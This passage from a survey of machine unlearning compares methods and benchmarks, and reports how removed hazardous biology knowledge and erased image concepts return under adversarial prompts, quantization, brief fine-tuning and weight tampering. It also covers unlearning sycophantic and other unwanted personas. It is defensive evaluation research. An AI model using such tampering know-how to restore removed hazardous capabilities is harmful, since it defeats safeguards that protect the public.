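Dorna and colleagues then compared eight unlearning methods, trying 27 settings for each. They combined scores for forgetting, utility and privacy using the harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. The privacy score measures how closely a model resembles a retrained one under membership inference attacks. The last column below leaves out privacy.

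| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined | Combined without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary training on "I don't know" | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
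| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the target token's logit. Gradient difference ranks last when the formula includes privacy and first when it doesn't. It makes the forgotten text far less likely than text the model has never seen, so an attacker can tell that someone removed it. A retrained model scores only 0.31 for forgetting, because it can still guess part of the answers. Without privacy, its combined score would be about 0.47, lower than the scores of six of the eight methods meant to imitate it. The formula without privacy therefore rewards excessive forgetting.

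Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because measuring privacy requires a retrained model that an engineer would not have. This favours settings that forget too much, which the final ranking then penalizes. They warn that the choice of settings and of formula can change the order considerably, and leave open which ranking is right. They also acknowledge criticism that the existing benchmarks are weak measures of progress.

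### A score for the depth of unlearning

All these metrics depend on what the model outputs. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, propose a score based on the model's hidden vectors. It uses the original model, which knows the target, a retrained model, which doesn't, and the unlearned model:

1. All three models read the same question and answer.
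2. At one layer, the program copies the retrained model's vectors into the original model, at the positions where it predicts the key words of the answer. The later layers of the original model then finish the calculation. The resulting fall in the answer's log-probability, $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell$, shows how much knowledge of the target layer $\ell$ normally carries.
3. The program repeats the step with the unlearned model's vectors, which gives $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell$.

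If unlearning has erased the knowledge at that layer, the two falls should be about equal. If it is still there, the original model can read it from the copied vectors and $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell$ will be close to zero. The score is a weighted average over the layers where $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell$ exceeds 0.05:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell / \Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell,\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell}$$

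A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means as little remains as in the retrained model. For example, Lee and colleagues examined the answer "historical fiction" in a model that had unlearned it through DPO with "I don't know". At layer 13, the log-probability fell by 1.299 with the retrained model's vectors but only by 0.299 with the unlearned model's, so the layer had lost 23% of what it should have lost. The score for the whole answer was 0.209.

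As a check, they applied the score to models trained without 10% or 50% of the forget set and got 0.153 and 0.496. They then compared the score with 19 other metrics on 150 unlearned models from the same eight methods. The score had the highest faithfulness (0.971) and robustness (0.932). Extraction strength was again the best metric that uses only outputs. Their robustness formula also penalizes falls in score, which reduces ROUGE's relearning figure to 0.20, so these numbers are not comparable with those from OpenUnlearning.

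A score of 0.77 best separates models with the knowledge from models without it, and Lee and colleagues suggest it as a threshold for erasure. An engineer without a retrained model can skip the second step and still rank models in almost the same order, but the scores will no longer be on the scale that the threshold depends on. The score can't detect excessive forgetting because it stops at 1, and the evidence for it so far comes only from short factual answers in TOFU.

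Their ranking of the eight methods put AltPO first and gave gradient difference a score of 0.686, compared with 0.009 in OpenUnlearning. Much of the gap is probably due to their including privacy when they chose the settings. A published ranking may therefore depend more on how the researchers chose the settings than on the methods themselves.

### Testing with prompts

Someone testing a hosted model can only send it text. They can rephrase a question, translate it, put related examples before it, or have a program search for wording that brings the target back. The Russian questions that recovered information about Harry Potter's friends are an example of this kind of test.

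*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods that train the weights of Llama 3 8B to make it unlearn hazardous biology, then applied five prompt-based attacks to the resulting models. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 0.25, the methods lowered accuracy from 0.70 to between 0.24 and 0.32. The strongest prompt-based attack on each model raised accuracy only to between 0.27 and 0.39.

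On this evidence alone, most of the eight methods would seem to have worked. But a tester cannot try every prompt, so the worst result found is only a lower limit on what a user could obtain.

### Quantization

Operators often quantize a model to save memory, with no intention of undoing anything. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size

$$s = \frac{\max|W|}{2^{N-1}}$$

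where $\max|W|$ is the largest weight in a group and $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.00625 with 8 bits and 0.1 with 4 bits. Suppose that unlearning moved a weight from 0.230 to 0.235. With 8 bits, the two values round to 0.23125 and 0.2375, so the change survives. With 4 bits, both round to 0.2 and it disappears.

If most weights round to the same values as they would have before unlearning, the quantized model is nearly the same as a quantized copy of the original. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026), found that forgotten knowledge returned this way at 4 bits. Unlearning is especially vulnerable because engineers use very low learning rates to protect utility, which spreads tiny changes over all the weights.

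Their remedy is to train a low-rank adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to the original weights. An adapter can be trained at learning rates at least ten times higher, so its changes are more likely to exceed the rounding step. The engineer merges the adapter into the model, then quantizes the merged model. The results below are Llama 2's scores on the Harry Potter part of MUSE for knowledge of the target and of the retained material.

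| Method | Target: full precision | Target: 4 bits | Retained: full precision | Retained: 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.12 | 36.35 | 69.56 | 51.05 |
| Ascent with KL penalty, all weights | 34.62 | 23.64 | 62.14 | 44.13 |
| Ascent with KL penalty, adapter | 0.00 | 0.00 | 62.19 | 50.30 |
| NPO with retain term, all weights | 33.39 | 25.64 | 60.09 | 50.17 |
| NPO with retain term, adapter | 36.63 | 36.64 | 59.65 | 58.10 |

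When training had changed all the weights, 4-bit quantization lowered the scores for both target and retained knowledge, as it did in the original model, so these figures do not show the forgotten knowledge returning. The adapter's most consistent benefit is better utility after quantization. With NPO and the adapter, the model scored as high on target knowledge as the quantized original, although word-for-word recitation fell. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty gained most from the adapter on the books, but on the news articles it caused almost no forgetting, with or without the adapter.

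Ranjan and colleagues report clearer evidence that the target can partly return. The memorization score for their layer-selection method nearly doubled when the model was quantized to 4 bits. Neither result predicts how another model will behave, but the check takes little compute, and a provider can run it on the version it plans to release.

### Looking inside the model

A tester who can read the hidden vectors can look for knowledge that never reaches the output. A simple technique, the logit lens, passes the vectors from a middle layer directly to the model's output layer to show which words they make most likely. For the "historical fiction" answer, the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801, compared with 0.209 for activation patching. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can shift the vectors into a form that the output layer can't decode but later layers of the original model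 still can.

They also examined a model that ordinary training had taught to answer "I don't know." Its depth score was 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and every other kind of answer. They suggest that "I don't know" contradicts a "yes" but not a person's name, so for answers such as names, training changed only the output. Only 21 of the 361 examples were yes-or-no questions, and the overall average score was 0.076.

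Reading a middle layer doesn't always help. Dorna and colleagues attached a separately trained output layer to layer 11 of their unlearned models, but the models did so badly on every metric that the researchers couldn't tell them apart and left the test out of their evaluation.

### Further training

A tester with access to the weights can also train the model a little further and see whether the target returns. A higher score alone is weak evidence that the target survived unlearning, since any model can learn biology from biology texts. The speed of recovery is more informative, so OpenUnlearning compares it with how quickly a model never trained on the material learns it.

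Che and colleagues had no such model for comparison, but they limited the extra training to 16 steps. They also tested other kinds of tampering, such as disturbing the activations or removing weights. The table gives accuracy on the hazardous-biology questions and a conversation score, which reflects fluency.

| Method | After unlearning | Strongest prompt-based attack | Strongest tampering attack | Conversation |
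|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

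Seven of the eight methods lost most of their effect. For six, a single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. A model could hardly learn a field of biology from so little text, so most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

Only TAR, which simulates relearning attacks during unlearning, kept accuracy low, at 0.36, but it also ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation. Gradient difference ruined the model just as badly, and its accuracy still returned to 0.67. A broken model can therefore still contain the hazardous knowledge, and the damage alone doesn't explain TAR's resistance.

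Representation rerouting, which redirects the activations produced by hazardous text, had the best balance of forgetting and utility before the attacks. After them, the model's accuracy returned to 0.66, so a good result on the usual measures did not predict whether the forgetting would last.

These tests are also useful to providers who keep their weights private. In 64 of the 65 versions that Che and colleagues tested, further training recovered at least as much as the strongest prompt-based attack. The same was true of 60 versions when they used private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute. So a provider can treat the result of further training as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve. All 65 versions came from one Llama model, so the pattern may differ for other models.

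### Erased images that return

Owners of image models often fine-tune them on a few photographs, for example to make them draw a particular dog. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested whether such ordinary fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept. They erased "gun" from Stable Diffusion with several methods, then fine-tuned each model on four pictures of a dog. The scores below are the rates at which the models produced the erased concept before and after fine-tuning with DreamBooth.

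| Method | Basic test: before | Basic test: after | Adversarial prompts: before | Adversarial prompts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| UCE | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Co-Erasing | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| ResAlign | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| SHACE | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The training pictures contained no guns, so the models must have kept the ability to draw them. The effect varies with the fine-tuning technique and the type of prompt. Two other techniques raised ESD's basic score only to 0.06 and 0.10, and under a second kind of adversarial prompt, ESD's score fell from 0.47 to 0.24 after DreamBooth.

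Li and colleagues based their method, SHACE, on the finding that some attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, hardly change when someone fine-tunes the original model. After erasure and further fine-tuning, the outputs of these heads also stay closest to the original model's. SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads and erases the target by changing other weights, where later fine-tuning should be less likely to undo the erasure.

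Their own comparisons only partly support this explanation. Without frozen heads, the basic score rose from zero to 0.34 after DreamBooth. With the stable heads frozen, it was 0.06, and freezing 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones did slightly better, at 0.04. Freezing the stable heads worked better against adversarial prompts, but much of that advantage already existed before fine-tuning. Freezing some heads therefore clearly helps, but the choice of heads matters less than the explanation implies. Li and colleagues also say that SHACE offers no general guarantee if someone deliberately fine-tunes the model on pictures of the erased concept.

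### A language-model method that claims durability

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) make the strongest recent claim for language models in *RepSelect*. They argue that unlearning is easy to reverse because unlearning and relearning change the same directions in the model's activations. When Llama 3.1 reads hazardous biology, the directions along which its activations vary most represent common words and broad subjects such as "virus". Its activations on ordinary text also vary along these directions, and the top 50 account for 36% of the variation on the retain set.

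These 50 directions accounted for 34% of the weight update from an attacker's further training, between 33% and 41% of the updates from existing unlearning methods, and about 6% of the update from RepSelect. Each percentage is a share of the part of the update that fell in all the main directions analysed.

RepSelect first trains a temporary adapter that brings out the unwanted behaviour. It then calculates the unlearning update but weakens its strongest directions. If $v_i$ is one of the top $k$ directions and $\lambda_i$ its strength, each activation $a$ becomes

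$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the $k$ strengths. A direction ten times stronger than the weakest keeps a tenth of its size, and the weakest stays as it was. The method treats the gradients at each layer's output in the same way, then discards the adapter.

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL on three models and five datasets. They attacked the unlearned models by training them further on related text, then measured how far the probability of the unwanted answers remained below its original level. RepSelect's reduction was 4 to 40 times larger than that of the best alternative for every combination of model and dataset. With Llama on biology, the attack raised the probability only from 0.017 to 0.033. An attacker who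 knew how RepSelect works and targeted the directions it had changed recovered less than one who used ordinary training.

Part of this lead comes from the rules of the comparison, which stopped every method once the model's predictions on general text had drifted by a small fixed amount. NPO and RMU had hardly reduced the hazardous knowledge by then, so on biology there was little forgetting that could be reversed.

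The results for behaviours are much weaker. When the target was encouraging cruelty to animals, other methods initially produced as much forgetting as RepSelect, but relearning undid it. RepSelect's effect persisted, but only as a 13% reduction in the average probability of each token. Sondej and colleagues point out that this reduction compounds over an answer, since $0.87^{50}$ is about 0.001 for 50 tokens. But that calculation applies to one exact answer, and a model can encourage cruelty with many different wordings.

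They avoided TOFU and MUSE because those benchmarks first fine-tune the model on the target knowledge, and knowledge added this way may be easier to remove permanently than knowledge from the original training. The same concern applies to OpenUnlearning and the depth score, which both depend on TOFU.

### What is known about each category

Of the four categories, fine-tuning has the most evidence against it. Hazardous knowledge returned after being removed with gradient difference, and guns returned after being erased with ESD. RepSelect and SHACE do better, but so far only their designers have reported results. Adversarial training during erasure protects image models against hostile prompts, which is a different problem from protecting them against later fine-tuning.

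There is less evidence from demanding tests for preference optimization, because none of the eight methods Che and colleagues studied belongs to this category. On TOFU, the depth scores were 0.82 for AltPO, 0.74 for SimNPO, 0.69 for DPO with "I don't know" and 0.62 for NPO, so only AltPO passed the suggested threshold. NPO reached about 0.82 when Lee and colleagues considered depth in choosing its settings. These results suggest that preference optimization can change more than the output, but TOFU can't show whether this holds for knowledge from the original training. For images, Li and colleagues did not include DUO or CePU in their fine-tuning tests.

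The evidence on locate-then-edit is mixed. RMU recovered to 0.57, the lowest among the methods that left the model usable, but still far above guessing. UCE changed little in the basic image test and more under adversarial prompts. Editing the layers that look up a fact limited relearning in Guo and colleagues' experiment, though only on one task. Neither OpenUnlearning nor the tampering study included formula-based edits to language models, such as AlphaEdit, so their resistance to relearning is largely unknown.

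Input control gives no protection once the weights are public. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPSD-Erase* that anyone can run the released image model without its filters or safety guidance. Anyone can likewise run a released language model without its prompt classifier. For a hosted model, the relevant tests use paraphrases and hostile prompts, but OpenUnlearning compares only methods that change the weights, so a direct comparison between those methods and input control under the same attacks is still missing.

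Zheng and colleagues propose a method that changes the model's weights by training it on its own unfinished pictures. They do not claim that the erasure survives later fine-tuning, arguing that retraining can in principle restore any erased concept.

### Filtering the training data instead

Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained without texts on dual-use biology kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. The unlearned models in the tampering study failed within 16 steps. The two experiments used different models and attacks, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) likewise cites work in which undoing data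 filtering took orders of magnitude more computation. It also cites experiments by Rathi and Radford on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, where filtering lowered performance on the removed subject more in larger models. Filtering is therefore the better-supported choice for a developer who knows before training what to leave out and plans to publish the weights. However, it depends on finding the relevant material, and meeting a later deletion request this way requires another training run.

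## Which kinds of target each category handles

A method that removes a celebrity's face may do nothing to prevent violent images, so success with one target doesn't guarantee success with another. In the current version of their survey, Feng and colleagues describe an unlearning request by the prompts that might elicit the target, a test for whether an output contains it, and the related content the model must still be able to generate. They rate how well each family of methods suits five kinds of target. Four of these families correspond roughly to the four categories, although the one closest to input control also includes methods that adjust the model's predictions during generation.

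| Target | Fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Locate-then-edit | Input control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular samples | First choice | Secondary | Possible | Possible |
| A person's identity | Possible | Secondary | First choice | Secondary |
| A relation between two things | Possible | Possible | Possible | First choice |
| A concept or style | First choice | Possible | First choice | Possible |
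| A behaviour | Possible | First choice | Possible | First choice |

These ratings are Feng and colleagues' judgements, which they did not test. They call the favoured families "natural starting points" and argue for them from the structure of each target. Fine-tuning, for example, seems to suit particular samples because its loss can penalize those samples directly. The ratings are best treated as hypotheses, and experiments support some better than others.

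### A passage or a picture

A memorized sample is present if the output closely resembles it. For protected samples $y_1, \dots, y_n$, Feng and colleagues score an output $y$ by its closest match:

$$h(y) = \max_i\, k(y, y_i)$$

Here $k$ is a measure of similarity, such as the share of matching words or the visual likeness of two pictures. Other articles about the same event, or other photographs of the same building, are close to the target, but the model should retain them.

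MUSE, which uses news articles and Harry Potter books, is the main language benchmark for this kind of target. It tests both whether a model can recite the text word for word and whether it knows the content. A method can succeed at one and fail at the other, as NPO with an adapter did after quantization. Reducing recitation alone might satisfy a publisher worried about copying, but not someone whose private details appear in the text.

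Fine-tuning has many results on MUSE but no clear advantage there, since even MASC did well only on the books. The survey rates input control lower, but it mostly beat gradient ascent when Pawelczyk and colleagues used it to hide a few training records. They did not test it on MUSE, and using it to hide a whole novel would be impractical because the text would have to go into every prompt.

Single memorized pictures are missing from both of the large image benchmarks, UnlearnCanvas and the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, which test only broader concepts.

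### A person

A person can be identified by a name, a nickname, a face, a voice or a description such as "the author of *Carrie*", so tests use face detectors and questions about the person's life. The model must still be able to depict and describe other people with similar names, faces or careers.

TOFU and RWKU, the two main language benchmarks for people, differ in where the model's knowledge comes from. TOFU uses invented authors, so researchers have to teach the model the facts and can train another model without the ones to be forgotten for comparison. RWKU uses real famous people whom the model learned about in its original training, and it has no retrained model for comparison.

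Preference optimization has handled identities better than the survey's rating of it as a secondary choice suggests. On TOFU, SimNPO roughly matched the locate-then-edit method RMU in the OpenUnlearning comparison. NPO also removed much of what a model knew about the people in RWKU, and CePU could remove a celebrity's face with limited damage to others.

For faces, the evidence supports the survey's first choice, locate-then-edit. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 33 targets: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten fictional characters and three kinds of sexual, violent or disturbing content. A language model wrote about 10,000 varied prompts for each target, because real users rarely ask for just "a photo of someone".

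The original model drew a recognizable celebrity in 62.8% of pictures. UCE, a locate-then-edit method, reduced this to 0.1%, while ESD, a fine-tuning method, reduced it to 8.5%. UCE also did less damage to related concepts. Moon and colleagues asked the models to draw 100 words close to each target according to CLIP. The original model drew 48% correctly, compared with 37% after UCE and 20% after ESD.

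With Safe Latent Diffusion, a form of inference guidance, the celebrity appeared in only 1.2% of pictures. An attack that searches for effective prompts raised this rate to 58.7%, about the same as for the original model, while the rate for UCE stayed at zero. This result is consistent with the doubts raised in the survey about relying on methods that don't change the weights to remove identities.

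### A person in words and pictures

Models that take both images and text can store a fact about someone in more than one way. After unlearning, a model might fail to give a woman's profession when shown her photograph but still give it when a user types her name, so testers have to try both the photograph and the name.

*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on MLLMU-Bench, a privacy benchmark, with 10% of the data to be forgotten. The overall score below averages forgetting, utility and robustness to attacks. MIP-Editor is a locate-then-edit method that changes paths of influential neurons across the two modalities.

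| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.622 |
| Trained without the forget set | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.638 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.574 |
| Gradient difference | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.647 |
| NPO | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.630 |
| RMU | 0.707 | 0.428 | 0.632 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.647 |

Gradient difference and MIP-Editor tie for first place, but the ranking means little because the forgetting score differs by only 0.009 between a model that learned the target and one that never saw it. Gradient difference scores far above both of these models, which suggests that the model it produced behaves differently from one that never saw the data.

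Chen and colleagues include text-only questions among their attacks but combine the results with those from other attacks, so their main comparison doesn't show how much each method leaves in the other modality. They also didn't test any input-control methods. A filter for such a model would have to recognize the person from a photograph as well as from a name.

### A relation between two things

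Sometimes the target is a single link, such as the one between a book and its author. The link remains if the model can produce either one from the other, or use the link as a step in a longer answer. Unlearning should remove only the link, so a model that can no longer name the author of *Pride and Prejudice* should still be able to describe the plot and explain who Jane Austen was.

Feng and colleagues favour input control here because an operator can delete the document that states the relation. For facts stored in the weights, the best evidence is for locate-then-edit, since AlphaEdit gave the best balance on the real-world facts that Li, Wang and colleagues tested. They did not try an instruction or a prompt classifier on the same facts.

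Brands are a newer target, and the aim is again to break a link. *LLM UNBRANDING* (Ożóg, Wojciechowska et al., 2026) aims to stop a model from bringing up a company when a general answer would do. When asked to describe a soft drink, the model shouldn't name Coca-Cola or describe a contoured bottle with white script on a red label, which identifies the drink just as well. The paper calls such clues textual trade dress. The model should keep its general knowledge about soft drinks and other brands.

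Their benchmark covers 20 brands with more than 5,300 prompts. Some ask for a recommendation or describe an everyday scene, while others use a slogan or ask directly about the company's history. Their own method, MUTE, searches for a good system instruction for each brand. A language model writes up to 24 candidates, and the program scores each one by

$$F = \frac{2(1-L)R}{(1-L)+R}$$

where $L$ is the share of answers that reveal the brand and $R$ the share of unrelated questions answered correctly. An instruction that made the model refuse everything would have $L = 0$ but also $R = 0$, and would score zero. The five best candidates serve as models for the next batch, and the search ends after four batches. The results below are percentages for Llama 3.1 8B.

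| Method | Names the brand | Reveals trade dress | Names any brand | World facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.5 | 37.1 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| Gradient difference | 46.8 | 33.4 | 73.8 | 76.1 |
| NPO | 50.8 | 37.8 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| SimNPO | 39.2 | 23.0 | 72.3 | 70.6 |
| Fixed instruction | 2.6 | 22.4 | 17.8 | 72.8 |
| MUTE | 1.2 | 10.7 | 15.9 | 74.2 |

A simple instruction suppressed the name better than every method that changes the weights, which supports the survey's preference for input control. Trade dress was harder to suppress, and on Llama, searching for a better instruction helped most with this target.

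However, the settings for the weight-changing methods may have been too mild. Even gradient ascent, which usually does severe damage to a model, left Llama almost unchanged and slightly more likely to name the brand. Ożóg and colleagues also interpret the low rate for "any brand" as evidence that MUTE is selective, but it could equally mean that the model now tends to avoid naming companies at all, which would be a failure if a user asked for a list of German car makers. The loss of general knowledge also varies by model. On Mistral, MUTE lowered the score for world facts from 64% to 51%.

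They included no locate-then-edit method. AlphaEdit would be an obvious candidate for unlearning slogans and founders, but it needs a specific fact to change, and a model's output can hint at Coca-Cola in many ways that involve no single fact.

### A style or an object

A style or an object has no fixed set of examples. Classifiers detect whether it is present, but their labels often differ from people's judgments in borderline cases. The similar concepts that the model should keep are also hard to list. Someone who erases Monet's style presumably wants to keep Renoir's, but the two share many of the features that make them recognizable.

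Zhang, Fan and colleagues designed UnlearnCanvas to measure this kind of damage. They collected 400 photographs, 20 for each of 20 kinds of object, and used an image-editing service to render each one in 60 styles. After fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results, they erased one style or object at a time and used a classifier to label the pictures the model then generated. Each training picture has both a style and an object label, so they could check whether erasing a style also damaged objects, or vice versa.

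The "forgotten" column gives the percentage of pictures requested with the target in which the classifier did not recognize the target. The other columns give the percentage of remaining styles and objects that the classifier still recognized.

| Method | Style forgotten | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object forgotten | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 99 | 81 | 94 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
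| FMN | 88 | 57 | 47 | 46 | 91 | 73 |
| UCE | 98 | 60 | 48 | 94 | 39 | 35 |
| Anchor-based erasure | 61 | 96 | 93 | 47 | 90 | 82 |
| SalUn | 86 | 90 | 95 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
| SEOT | 57 | 95 | 84 | 23 | 96 | 83 |
| SPM | 61 | 92 | 84 | 71 | 91 | 82 |
| EDiff | 92 | 74 | 99 | 87 | 94 | 48 |
| SHS | 96 | 80 | 43 | 81 | 81 | 68 |

ESD removes styles well, but when it erases an object, the model also loses about half of the other objects and more than half of the styles. The pictures it produces in place of the erased object often contain nothing identifiable, and the classifier mostly labels them "sea" or "trees". SalUn replaces the target with another concept chosen at random, and its pictures keep clearer outlines and more of the requested style. Its results are the most even, but it leaves more of the target than ESD does.

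SEOT, which changes the prompt's embedding, is the only input-control method in the comparison. It preserves other concepts well but fails to remove the object in more than three quarters of pictures. This result is much weaker than what Xiong and colleagues report for Semantic Surgery, a later method of the same kind, so SEOT shouldn't stand for the whole category.

Hostile prompts weakened every method. The forgetting score fell below 60% for all nine, and UCE's fell from above 90% to below 50%.

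Zhang, Fan and colleagues also tested a narrower target, a combination such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. The model should still draw dogs in other styles and other things in Van Gogh's style, so the task resembles breaking a link between two facts. ESD prevented 91% of the target pictures, but the classifier recognized only 5% of other objects in the same style and 15% of the same object in other styles. With SalUn, it recognized 62% and 71% of these, but SalUn prevented only 42% of the target pictures, and none of the nine methods did well on both measures.

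### When the ranking changes

The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark shows how the ranking of methods depends on the target. It leaves out objects because Moon and colleagues doubt that anyone would want a model to forget something as general as a car. The table gives the percentage of pictures that still contained the target after unlearning.

| Method | Celebrities | Artists' styles | Fictional characters | Sexual, violent or disturbing content |
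|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.8 | 63.8 | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| ESD | 8.5 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 34.3 |
| Anchor-based erasure | 2.2 | 41.3 | 33.0 | 43.8 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2 | 19.9 | 16.3 | 32.7 |
| Receler | 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 27.2 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 36.3 | 3.4 | 60.3 |
| MACE | 0.2 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 34.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 1.2 | 21.3 | 34.9 | 33.9 |

UCE ranks first for celebrities, second for characters, sixth for styles and last for unsafe content, where it changes almost nothing. ESD ranks last for celebrities but second for styles. UCE probably does better on celebrities and characters because most prompts refer to them by name, and UCE edits how the model responds to names. Violence has no such name and can enter a picture through a battlefield, a wound or a street fight. Moon and colleagues suggest that this range of words makes unsafe content hard to remove.

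Receler, which trains an added module against hostile prompts, removed the other three kinds of target most thoroughly, but it damaged their neighbours. After it erased Pikachu, the model drew a banana in one picture out of ten, down from eight. With UCE, the figure was six. Pikachu and bananas share little except the colour yellow, so a target's neighbours can include things that someone writing a preservation list might not think of.

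UCE's results on styles differ between the two image benchmarks. It removed 98% of the target style in UnlearnCanvas but left an artist's style in 36% of pictures in the tests by Moon and colleagues, whose detector recognized only about 83% of styles correctly. It also did heavy damage in UnlearnCanvas and almost none to the neighbours of artists' styles in the other benchmark, which suggests that the edit was much stronger in UnlearnCanvas. UnlearnCanvas also targets uniform styles that the researchers had just taught the model, while Moon and colleagues used varied prompts and targeted real artists from the model's original training, a setting closer to a real request from an artist.

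Neither benchmark includes preference optimization. The DUO and CePU papers report results for nudity, celebrities or objects, but no comparable tests on artists' styles. Preference pairs for styles should be easy to make, since the same scene can be drawn in two styles.

### A field of knowledge

A field such as virology contains thousands of facts, and a user can ask about them in many ways. The survey's table has no row for whole fields as targets. WMDP, the standard benchmark, covers hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. After unlearning, the model still has to retain ordinary science, including much of what a medical student needs to know about viruses.

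All four categories have results on WMDP, but rarely in the same experiment. ECO beat RMU in all three subjects. Sondej and colleagues compared fine-tuning, preference optimization and locate-then-edit on hazardous biology, but not input control. Pan and Wang measured their filter's refusal rate, which can't be compared directly with multiple-choice accuracy.

Input control scores best on this benchmark for hosted models, as long as prompts resemble those the filter was built for. It offers no protection when the weights are published, and few of the weight changes made by the other methods survived further training.

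### A behaviour

When the target is a behaviour, whether an answer shows it depends on the prompt. For example, "You're completely right" is sycophantic only if the user is wrong or the model hasn't checked. Feng and colleagues expect preference optimization to suit such targets, because it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to define the bad behaviour.

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five personas, or consistent ways of answering: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. The unlearned model may still explain what sycophancy is, but it must not become sycophantic even when the system prompt tells it to. Each persona has a desirable counterpart, such as honest and supportive, which the model must still be able to adopt. A language model scores the answers to new questions from 0 (the persona dominates every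 answer) to 100 (it never appears).

Their own method, PACE, takes pairs of answers to the same question, one in the unwanted persona and one in its counterpart. The average difference between the model's hidden vectors for the two gives a direction $v$. Training then pushes the model's state along this direction below a limit, before it writes the first word:

$$L_{\text{erase}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\; v^T h_i - s_i + m\big)$$

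where $h_i$ is the hidden vector after a prompt that requests the persona, $s_i$ is the original model's position along $v$ when the prompt requests the counterpart, and $m$ is a margin. If $v^T h_i$ is 5, $s_i$ is 1 and $m$ is 1, the loss is 5, and it reaches zero once $v^T h_i$ has fallen to 0. A second term keeps the rest of the vector pointing the same way as the counterpart's, so that the model has a sensible answer to give instead. PACE locates a direction and a layer in advance, as locate-then-edit methods do, but in these tests it trained all the weights.

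| Method | Llama: sycophantic | Llama: hallucinating | Qwen: sycophantic | Qwen: hallucinating | Gemma: sycophantic | Gemma: hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.6 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 7.9 |
| Gradient difference | 30.8 | 68.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| NPO | 99.5 | 8.8 | 69.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| RMU | 10.2 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 11.8 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| PACE | 100.0 | 93.6 | 79.6 | 94.2 | 77.9 | 75.5 |

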